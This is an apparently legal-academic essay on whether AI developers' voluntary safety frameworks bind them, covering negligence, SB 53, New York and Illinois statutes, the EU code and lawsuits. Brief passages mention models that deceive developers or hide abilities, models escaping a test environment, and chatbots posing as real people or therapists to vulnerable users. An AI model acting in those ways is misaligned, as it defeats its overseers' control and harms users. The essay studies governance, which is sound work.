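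On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's recent safety measures as voluntary steps that it hoped "to formalize over time". The pause is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic thought it was obliged to pause.

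OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. OpenAI's April 2025 version allowed it to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind observed in February 2025 that one company's security measures achieve much less if the rest of the field does not adopt them.

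### Did companies keep the White House commitments?

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had an insider threat detection program. They looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

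The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple scored 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower one fits their other results. Eleven companies scored zero and three met two of the three indicators. If the remaining two companies met one each, the total is 8 of a possible 48 indicators met, or 17 per cent.

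A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, companies had not promised to publish proof of what they did, and publishing details of security measures can help thieves. The scores are therefore a better guide to disclosure than to conduct, and some are too generous. Companies scored 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated images and audio, partly because those that made no such models received full marks. Meta's partnerships with child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

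The scores also do not show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they had commercial reasons to do that anyway.

The two researchers agreed 76 per cent of the time, which may be the most useful figure for a court. They disagreed in 117 of 480 cases, even though they had the same documents and were trying to apply the same criteria. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, and a judge asked to enforce the commitments as a contract would face the same ambiguity.

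### How far the commitments resemble social rules

Voluntary commitments are only partly comparable to a promise between spouses or a constitutional convention, though people often regard them as unenforceable in the same way. In some respects, the comparison makes the commitments look better than they are.

On Hart's account, a social rule needs both regular compliance and acceptance that compliance is owed. The evidence that companies regularly comply with the AI commitments is thin. For example, Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming for all the risks listed in the White House text. In *Con-Stan*, insurers normally looked to brokers for their premiums, but even that practice was not regular enough to become a contract term.

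There is some evidence that Anthropic accepts its own policy as a rule. In October 2024, it published a list of ways it had fallen short of the policy, including finishing a round of tests three days late (Anthropic 2026). People who accept a rule criticise themselves in this way. But Anthropic also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which it could do only because it had written the rule.

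Outsiders treat the commitments as something a company can break. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. But Hart's test requires standards shared within a group, and developers do not seem to have had one. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". If developers had shared a rule against going ahead without safeguards, those competitors would have been breaking it.

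The commitments also lack a clear recipient. Mr Balfour promised his wife £30 a month, and both of them knew what that meant. The White House and Seoul texts do not specify who may insist on performance, and the companies that signed them may not have agreed on what the texts required.

The comparison fails in other respects, because the commitments are in writing and nobody has to reconstruct them from precedents or a conversation in a pub. The companies that publish them also gain from being believed. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that customers sometimes respond the same way. This is close to Levin's reason for holding Blue Cross to its personnel manual, although only the employees whose loyalty the manual had won could enforce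 it.

The reasons judges gave for staying out of the earlier disputes also apply poorly here. Atkin thought that spouses should regulate their own promises, but somebody injured by a model she has never used has no relationship with its developer through which to settle the dispute. Courts avoid enforcing conventions partly because they might end up choosing the government. A judge who finds that a company was careless takes no power from Parliament or Congress, and legislators can change the result with an ordinary statute. Judges may still hesitate because the technology is difficult, but in medicine they have handled that problem by listening to experts rather than refusing to hear cases.

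### The invented pledge in four kinds of claim

The company in the invented example wrote, "We will not release a model rated high-risk until safeguard S is in place", and then released one before S was in place. Suppose S blocks requests for help breaking into hospital computers. A criminal uses the new model to shut down a hospital's network, and a patient suffers brain damage because doctors cannot see her scans. The hospital is one of the company's customers.

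The hospital could sue in *contract* if its agreement with the company included the pledge. Even then, the company might be bound only by whatever version of the policy was current at the time. The hospital would also have to overcome any clause limiting the company's liability. The patient has no contract with the company, and the workers who sued Wal-Mart failed when they tried to rely on someone else's contract.

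To turn a *custom* into a contract term, the hospital would have to prove that practically everyone in the trade knew that developers hold back high-risk models until their safeguards work, and that developers did so out of obligation. Frameworks that make delay depend on what competitors do are evidence against such a custom.

The patient could use custom differently, as evidence of negligence, and the practice would not have to be universal. Showing that three of the five leading developers already ran a safeguard like S would help show that it was practical and affordable, as the evidence about safety glass did for the New York tenant. In many American courts, she could also use the company's own pledge to show that it knew of the danger and thought S a sensible precaution. She would still have to persuade the jury that a reasonable developer would have waited.

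The pledge could also help her hold the company liable even though a criminal carried out the attack. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a third party's misuse usually relieves a developer of liability only if the developer could not have foreseen it. This company can hardly say that it did not foresee attacks on hospitals, because it designed S to stop them. Some courts might still refuse to hold it responsible, as some have in cases against gun manufacturers. She must also prove that S would have stopped the attack, and the company may reply that the criminal could have used a competitor's model.

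A claim based on a *voluntary undertaking* would add little here, because the company created the risk by releasing the model and so probably owed the patient a duty of care even without the pledge. The doctrine matters more when a company promises help that it had no duty to give. An injured patient might need it if a developer promised to warn hospitals about attacks made with other companies' models and then did so carelessly. She would have to show that the developer had begun giving warnings, or that the hospital had relied on the promise and given up some other protection.

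A *deception* claim depends on whether the company left the pledge on its website after deciding to release the model early. A misled customer in California would also have to prove that she lost money, and the FTC would have to prove that the pledge was likely to affect customers' choices. Neither claim would compensate the patient. A company that announces the change before the release, as Anthropic promises to do with revisions to its policy, largely avoids liability for deception to later customers.

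The patient's best claim is therefore negligence, in which the court treats the pledge as evidence but does not enforce it. If S had been ready but the attack had used a method that S did not block, she would have no claim based on the pledge, though she might still win if the company had been careless in another way.

### Do voluntary standards already have legal weight?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts will give voluntary standards considerable weight in such cases. They write that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards, customs and best practices as "strongly probative of negligence". That seems a little too strong, given the mixed American decisions that Hurwitz and Lu collected.

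Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, go further and argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force". Their main example is the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. An accompanying document recommends that developers have a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues reason that:

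1. *The T.J. Hooper* allows a court to demand reasonable precautions even if an industry does not usually take them.
2. NIST's recommendations are probably reasonable, because it is even-handed and consults widely.
3. The companies have acknowledged serious risks and committed to following NIST's standards.
4. Many of them appear to have no plan to halt, so they are already in breach of a duty of care.

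The first step is right, but it does not give NIST's framework the force of law. Hand decided for himself that tugs needed radios, and a court could also decide for itself that a NIST recommendation was unnecessary. NIST also lets developers apply its framework "as best suits their needs", which makes it hard to say when a developer has violated it.

The third step overstates what the companies signed. The White House text commits them to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards, and gives NIST's framework as an example. A company could keep that promise by joining a forum, without adopting NIST's recommendation about a plan to halt.

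As for the conclusion, a company without a plan has not committed the tort of negligence until its carelessness injures somebody. Elsewhere in the paper, Kierans and colleagues claim more modestly that courts may treat voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable practice, especially when a company has publicly committed to them, which is consistent with the case law.

Bryan Choi, a law professor, doubts that courts have a stable standard to use. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Choi observes that reasonableness works well when a community agrees on its norms. But software developers have argued for decades about good practice, with little evidence that any one approach is clearly safer. In its own framework, NIST acknowledges a "current lack of consensus" on how to measure AI risks reliably.

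Choi sees some hope that the developers of advanced AI will agree on methods more easily than software developers did, because they are few and use similar techniques. But he suggests that while practices are still changing quickly, the law might do better to treat AI developers like doctors, who can defend themselves by showing that they followed an established school of practice. Experts would have to testify about what the industry does, and courts could still condemn practices that were obviously unacceptable.

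Choi's alternative has a particular weakness in this industry. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment because it feared that the least careful developers would set the pace. If courts judged developers by what other developers do, the least careful could also help set the legal standard. A company that relaxed its safeguards to keep up with a competitor could point to that competitor as proof that the weaker safeguards were customary. Courts could limit the problem by requiring a practice to have a logical basis, as the House of Lords did in *Bolitho*, but they would then need to examine the risks themselves, which Choi's proposal was meant to spare them.

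Experts may disagree about how to measure whether a model could help someone design a weapon. They are less likely to disagree about whether a company that has rated its model high-risk should release it without the safeguard it said was necessary. In that case the claimant does not need an industry-wide standard, although the company can still try to show that it had good reasons to change its mind.

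### Would liability discourage testing and promises?

If a safety test can become evidence against the company that ran it, the company has a reason not to run it. This is a version of the concern in *Fonda* about cautious company rules. The concern may be more serious with AI developers, because outsiders depend heavily on them for information about what their models can do.

If courts held developers liable only for dangers they knew about, developers would have a financial reason not to test. Suppose a test costs £1 million and has a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw that would cost £5 million to fix and would cause £30 million of harm if left. A developer that tested would pay £1 million for the test and an average of £500,000 for repairs, or £1.5 million in total. A developer that did not test would pay nothing, even if the flaw caused harm.

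Negligence law can also penalise a company for failing to check for risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a company that releases a model without carefully evaluating how criminals might misuse it could plausibly be liable for the resulting harm. If courts always held such a company liable, skipping the test would cost an average of £3 million, twice as much as testing. But if victims could prove fewer than half of their cases, skipping it would be cheaper than testing. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect proof to be a problem, since the victim of a theft may never discover that the thief used AI.

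A company can avoid making promises more easily than it can avoid testing. No general rule of negligence requires it to publish a safety framework, and if it publishes nothing, claimants have less to quote. Kierans and colleagues reply that thorough records also protect a developer, because it can use them to prove that it took care. That is a good reason to keep records but a weaker reason to publish firm commitments, since a developer can show a court its internal documents without having promised the public anything.

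It is unclear whether fear of lawsuits has shaped the commitments so far. Anthropic cited competition when it replaced its promise to pause with public goals and conditional promises. But lawyers might recommend the same wording to reduce liability, so the texts alone cannot show which concern mattered more.

One answer to the objection is to protect companies that follow an approved standard. Kierans and colleagues want NIST to write more detailed templates that would give compliant developers a "safe harbor", meaning protection from liability. They also propose a federal certification program that would cap certified companies' liability. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped American nuclear operators' liability for accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry.

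A liability cap helps a company plan, but it does not reduce the harm an accident causes, as Kierans and colleagues acknowledge. Victims or taxpayers would bear any loss above the cap. A complete safe harbour would also revive something like the rule in *Titus*, with the approved standard in place of trade custom. If the standard fell behind the technology, a developer could follow it, cause harm that a better precaution would have prevented, and owe nothing. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures may protect companies that comply with regulations, but urge caution.

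A legislature could keep a developer's voluntary safety tests out of evidence instead of protecting the developer from liability. The developer would still be liable for carelessness that the claimant proved in other ways. American courts similarly do not generally let claimants use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. But the tests may be the only good evidence of what the developer knew, and the injured patient would have to prove her case without them.

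## Statutes that bind AI developers to their own safety frameworks, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025 California created a claim over broken pledges that only one official can bring. It requires proof only of the breach, whereas claims in contract, negligence or deception require more.

### What SB 53 requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. A State Assembly committee described the replacement, SB 53, as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. The law took effect in January 2026.

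The main duties in California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

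A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

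The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its risk thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The developer describes its own approach to each subject. SB 53 sets no risk threshold, requires no particular safeguard and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. A framework with a very high threshold satisfies the text as well as one with a low one.

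Under SB 53, the developer can also change its rules, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. Notice can therefore follow the change, whereas Michigan's employers had to give their staff reasonable notice of such changes. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to narrow a security standard eight days before applying it would still be lawful if Anthropic published its reasons.

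SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misread its own framework might have a defence for saying it had complied, but not for failing to comply.

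Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. SB 53 leaves open how to count violations, so a court would have to decide whether a company that ignored one rule for three models had committed one violation or three.

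The Attorney General may have trouble finding out about a breach, because much of what a framework covers happens inside the company. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report a violation, and lets them sue an employer that retaliates.

A judge who imposed the penalty would be enforcing the company's rule in Ahmed and colleagues' sense. The Attorney General would not have to show that anybody was hurt or that the company had been careless. Because a statute requires the company to obey the rule, it would no longer be a purely non-legal norm, but the company wrote it and could still rewrite it.

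### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, it would have stopped a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026.

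The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains no ban on release and follows SB 53 closely, but it requires developers to describe their methods "in detail". It also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make regulations and consider requiring developers to publish more information.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent firm every year to check whether they have substantially complied with their framework duties. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. Most of SB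 315 takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow a framework starts | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as New York |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
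| Private claims for breaking the statute | Not mentioned for the framework duties | The statute creates none | The statute creates none |
| Outside check on compliance | No dedicated office or required audit | Office with power to make regulations | Annual independent audit |

All three states ban false statements about the framework, with the same exception for good faith. Illinois legislators added the provision on private claims by amendment, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

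### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets the basic duties itself rather than leaving them to companies. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are broad, and a code of practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies and others, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

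A company that signs the code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission, which enforces these duties, said it would focus on whether signatories were following the code. A company that has not signed must show that it complies in some other adequate way, and can expect more requests for information. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the company's commitments under the code.

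Signing the code does not change a company's duties under the Act or the maximum fine, which is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that leaves the code is still bound by the Act. To fine a company, the Commission would have to show that the company had broken the Act, not just the code, though a signatory that ignored the code would have lost its easiest way of proving that it had complied with the Act.

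Harmonised standards carry more legal weight than the code. The Commission asks a European standards body to write a technical standard, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the Act, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers, much as Texas law has a presumption in favour of carmakers that meet federal safety standards. Signing the code brings no such presumption. Under the Act, companies can rely on the code until a harmonised standard is available.

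The code also calls for each signatory to write its own safety framework. But even if a company followed every rule in a very lax framework, the Commission could still argue that the company had failed to reduce systemic risks as the Act requires. California's Attorney General has no equivalent argument under SB 53.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) described that framework as a commitment not to release a high-risk model before implementing safeguards. This commitment is very close to the pledge in the invented example.

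The dispute was about safeguards for models that OpenAI's own staff use. These safeguards are supposed to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or otherwise works against the developer's intentions. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI's framework required them for any model with High cybersecurity capability and that the company did not appear to have them in place.

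OpenAI had anticipated the objection in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. It wrote that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every such model needed the safeguards. OpenAI had meant to require them only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It promised to make this clearer in future versions.

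The safeguards were apparently not ready. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report that internal deployment risks would require. Its defence therefore depended on the wording and on whether the model had long-range autonomy.

On the second point, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the model had shown no such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). But OpenAI had also written that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

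OpenAI was more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level in cybersecurity, but treated the model as High because it could not rule this out. If it had applied the same approach to autonomy, it might have had to install the safeguards even under its own interpretation of the framework.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, had read the relevant documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. SB 53 somewhat supports this argument because it lets a developer change its framework whenever it likes. OpenAI could have published a narrower rule and its reasons in January, then released the model with little risk of breaking the framework.

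The disagreement continued after the release. After OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported in July that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its framework under SB 53. It also summarises the safety framework OpenAI keeps under the European code. The document covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over a model. It defines three tiers of increasing capability for each risk except manipulation, which has none because OpenAI considered its approach to that risk still exploratory.

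OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the system cards for these models mentioned no tiers. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied, and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

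The wording of the May document helps OpenAI somewhat, because it commits the company to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". There were no tiers for manipulation, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken a promise to assign one.

For cyberattacks, little more than the tier's label may be missing. The definition of tier 2 is almost the same as that of High capability in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. OpenAI had also rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, and that rating seems to correspond to tier 3. Anyone who read it already knew that OpenAI considered the model extremely capable.

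The Midas Project's complaint is stronger for loss of control. The group said the Preparedness Framework contained no assessment of that risk, so readers could not work out the tier from another rating. In the May document, OpenAI wrote that it "currently" estimated how likely and severe loss-of-control harms would be, and reviewed the tiers for each category before accepting a risk. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish a summary of its framework assessments and their results by the time it releases a model.

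If OpenAI made the loss-of-control assessment that its framework describes, it had to publish a summary. If it did not make the assessment, it seems to have departed from the framework, unless "where appropriate and practicable" excused it. The absence of tiers from the system cards does not show whether OpenAI made the assessment, because it could have assigned tiers internally, or published a summary elsewhere or in different terms.

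The distinction in *Kleinwort Benson* between describing a policy and promising to keep it matters less under SB 53. The framework is supposed to describe what the developer does, and the developer must then comply with that description. A present-tense sentence such as "we review the risk tiers" can therefore bind the company, and may also count as a misleading statement if it is untrue.

### Who decides what a self-written rule means?

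If the Attorney General sued, a judge would decide what the framework required. SB 53 contains no rule that the company's own interpretation prevails. Courts have several ways of interpreting disputed words, and they lead to different results here.

In contract cases, courts usually give words the meaning a reasonable reader would. If the words remain ambiguous, courts often choose the reading that is worse for the party that wrote them. Both approaches would hurt OpenAI, which wrote its Preparedness Framework and admitted that readers could read it as the Midas Project did.

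But the Attorney General would be seeking a penalty, and courts are reluctant to punish a defendant under a rule that did not give fair warning. The fair-warning argument has some force, even if it is a little odd coming from the company that wrote the rule, because the statute turned documents that companies had written voluntarily into legal duties.

American courts face a similar problem when a government agency interprets its own regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that judges should sometimes defer to the agency, but only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the agency's reading is reasonable. The reading must also reflect the agency's considered judgment, not an excuse devised afterwards. A developer has a weaker claim to deference than an agency, because it is not accountable to the public and profits from a lenient reading. Even if a court applied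 the same test to OpenAI, the company would need to show that it had understood the rule this way before it wanted to release GPT-5.3-Codex. Meeting minutes or earlier drafts might settle the point.

In practice the company's reading stands unless the Attorney General challenges it. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny whether it was investigating OpenAI. An investigation could end without the public learning which reading the office thought correct. Without a ruling or official guidance, other developers can only guess how strictly a court would read their frameworks. Canada's government, by contrast, had an authoritative statement of what convention required of it before it approached the provinces again in 1981.

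Illinois may produce interpretations more regularly. From 2028 an auditor will have to decide whether each large developer has complied with its framework, and report any material deviation and the developer's reasons for it. The auditor's view will not bind a court, and auditors that want to be hired again may be reluctant to offend the company. But under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to persuade an outsider with access to its unredacted documents that its reading was right. New York's office could address the problem earlier by regulating how precise a framework must be.

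### Do these laws lead to weaker or vaguer rules?

The worry in *Fonda* applies here too, because a company that can be penalized for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules it is unlikely to break.

OpenAI's May document is some evidence that this is happening. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements" and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further. The two documents "together" describe its practices, so arguably both still bind it. But if a court treated only the newer one as the framework under SB 53, OpenAI could break a stricter promise in the Preparedness Framework without violating its duty to comply. The newer document also has many qualifications, such as "as appropriate".

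Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause a month after SB 53 took effect, which fits the theory, although it gave competition as its reason.

There is also evidence against the theory. The Seoul commitments and OpenAI's April 2025 framework contained vague or conditional promises before any statute could penalize companies for breaking them. The May document is also broader in some respects than the Preparedness Framework. It includes loss of control and manipulation, two of the four risks that signatories of the European code must address. The code also calls for signatories to define tiers of risk, so without it the tiers that the Midas Project asked about might not exist.

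The statutes make some kinds of weakening more visible, because the developer must publish and justify each material change. They also prevent large developers from abandoning their frameworks altogether, as companies could when frameworks were voluntary. But they specify which subjects a framework must cover, not how strict it must be. Companies therefore seem more likely to add qualifications under each heading than to drop whole subjects.

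The penalties may be too small to much affect how companies word their frameworks. Suppose a strict rule would make a company delay a model for a month and lose $50 million in sales. If the company breaks the rule and has an even chance of paying California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, its expected penalty is $500,000, one-hundredth of the lost sales. A penalty that small gives the company little reason to obey the rule or to weaken it in advance. Bad publicity and private lawsuits could easily cost more.

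It is too early to separate the effect of these laws from the effect of competition. A useful study would compare successive frameworks from large developers with those from developers below the $500 million threshold. California does not require these smaller developers to publish or follow a framework. If only the large developers' rules became vaguer, that would be better evidence of the laws' effect than the timing of any single revision.

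### Could an injured person use a breach?

The New York and Illinois statutes create no private right to sue over violations, but all three states preserved rights and remedies under other laws. The patient in the invented example could not sue the developer merely for ignoring its framework, but she could still sue for negligence and offer the breach as evidence.

The statutes may make that evidence more persuasive. The legislatures of California and New York both recorded that the major developers had already established safety frameworks as "an industry best practice". A claimant could quote this to show what careful developers do. Courts that exclude a company's private rules would also have less reason to exclude a framework, since the developer now has a legal duty to follow it. The concern in *Fonda* was about companies that chose to be cautious, and a large developer can no longer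 avoid creating such evidence by declining to publish a framework.

She might also argue that breaking the framework broke a safety statute and was therefore negligence per se. But the legislatures let each company write its own rules, so this argument would put a developer with a stricter framework in a worse position, like the supermarket with the stricter manual. A court might also decide that the statutes are mainly about transparency. And the patient's injury may not be the kind of harm they address. The attack hurt one person, and if a criminal directed the model throughout, that would be "meaningful human oversight," which excludes a cyberattack from the definition.

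A customer in California may have another route. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers use the state's Unfair Competition Law to sue over violations of a federal statute that gave them no right to sue. A customer who paid for a model because of its developer's framework could try the same approach for a violation of SB 53. The developer would answer that the legislature left enforcement to the Attorney General. The customer could reply that this restriction applies only to the civil penalty, which she is not seeking. Even if the customer won, the injured patient would receive nothing.

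A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would protect a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and met other conditions. A developer that had merely been careless could use its protocol as part of its defence. The railway in *Titus* at least had to point to what other railways did, whereas this developer would be relying on a document it wrote itself.

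## Lawsuits that cite AI companies' safety promises, 2024 to December 2026

People who sued AI companies between 2024 and 2026 mostly relied on product liability, consumer protection, public nuisance and other law that long predates the state frameworks statutes. But they often quoted the companies' own rules and promises to support their claims. Most of their assertions are still unproven. Of the cases below, only Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI reached a trial, and the jury found only that he had sued too late.

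### Two deaths and the companies' own rules

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court in Orlando. Her claims included negligence, product liability and deceptive practices.

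Garcia relied partly on Google's safety standards. The founders of Character Technologies had built an earlier chatbot while working at Google, and according to her complaint, Google would not release it because it did not meet those standards. The founders then left and started their company. Garcia used Google's refusal as evidence that it knew the technology was dangerous when it later supported the new company. She did not accuse Google of breaking its standards, since on her account it had followed them.

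Garcia's deception claim concerned characters that told users they were real people or licensed therapists. The defendants mainly argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbots' output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also accepted that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, and so could owe users a duty of care.

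At that point the judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

Matthew and Maria Raine's lawsuit against OpenAI depends much more on a written policy. They sued in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam took his own life. He had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months. The Raines quote the Model Spec, OpenAI's public guidelines for how its models should behave. According to their amended complaint, OpenAI's guidelines in 2022 told the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. They allege that by May 2024 OpenAI wanted the model to stay in such conversations, and that it later moved suicide from its list of forbidden subjects to a category that called only for care.

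The Raines argue mainly that OpenAI's policy was itself unsafe, rather than that OpenAI ignored it, and that OpenAI had already written a safer one. The 2022 guideline helps their case because it suggests that a precaution was practical, as other landlords' use of safety glass did in the New York tenant's case.

A written policy may be unusually useful in such cases. To prove a design defect, a claimant usually identifies the part of the design that was wrong and a better alternative. The National Law Review notes that AI developers may say this analysis does not fit their products, because nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming. But people at OpenAI wrote the Model Spec and could have written it differently. The Raines would still have to show that the document influenced the answers their son received, since a model does not reliably follow its developer's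 guidelines.

OpenAI could reply that refusing to talk to a suicidal teenager may do more harm than continuing the conversation. If it had good clinical reasons for the change, the earlier rule only looked more cautious. A jury would have to hear from experts on this, much as the judge did in *Bolitho*.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also relied on its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited users from using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting round its safeguards. OpenAI therefore wants the court to treat its written rules as a standard that Adam failed to meet, while the Raines want to use those rules against OpenAI. The terms may help OpenAI argue that he misused the product, but they are weaker evidence if the company knew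 that teenagers often ignored them.

Causation is a serious obstacle for the Raines. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a choice that broke the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death, although they recognise exceptions. The Raines' claim does not depend on OpenAI having promised anything, so they avoid arguments about puffery.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that by October 2026, California's courts had combined many of the private lawsuits over ChatGPT into one coordinated proceeding. It also reports that a campaigning law group filed four more suits on October 14 and expected them to join that proceeding. The Raines' allegations about the Model Spec remain unproved.

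### Musk and OpenAI's founding statements

Elon Musk argued that OpenAI's early promises were binding in themselves. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In February 2024 he sued in San Francisco Superior Court, claiming that OpenAI's incorporation documents and emails among its founders amounted to a "Founding Agreement". In one email, Sam Altman proposed a laboratory whose technology would be used for the good of the world, and Musk replied, "Agree on all." OpenAI answered that no such agreement existed and that Musk himself had supported a for-profit structure.

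Musk withdrew that suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court in California in August. He now relied on the law of charitable trusts as well as contract law. A charitable trust, unlike a contract, does not require an exchange. It arises when somebody gives property and shows an intention that the recipient must use it for a charitable purpose. An informal statement of purpose too vague to be a contract could therefore bind OpenAI if Musk had given the money on that basis. He would still need to show that the founders had meant to create a duty rather than just describe their hopes.

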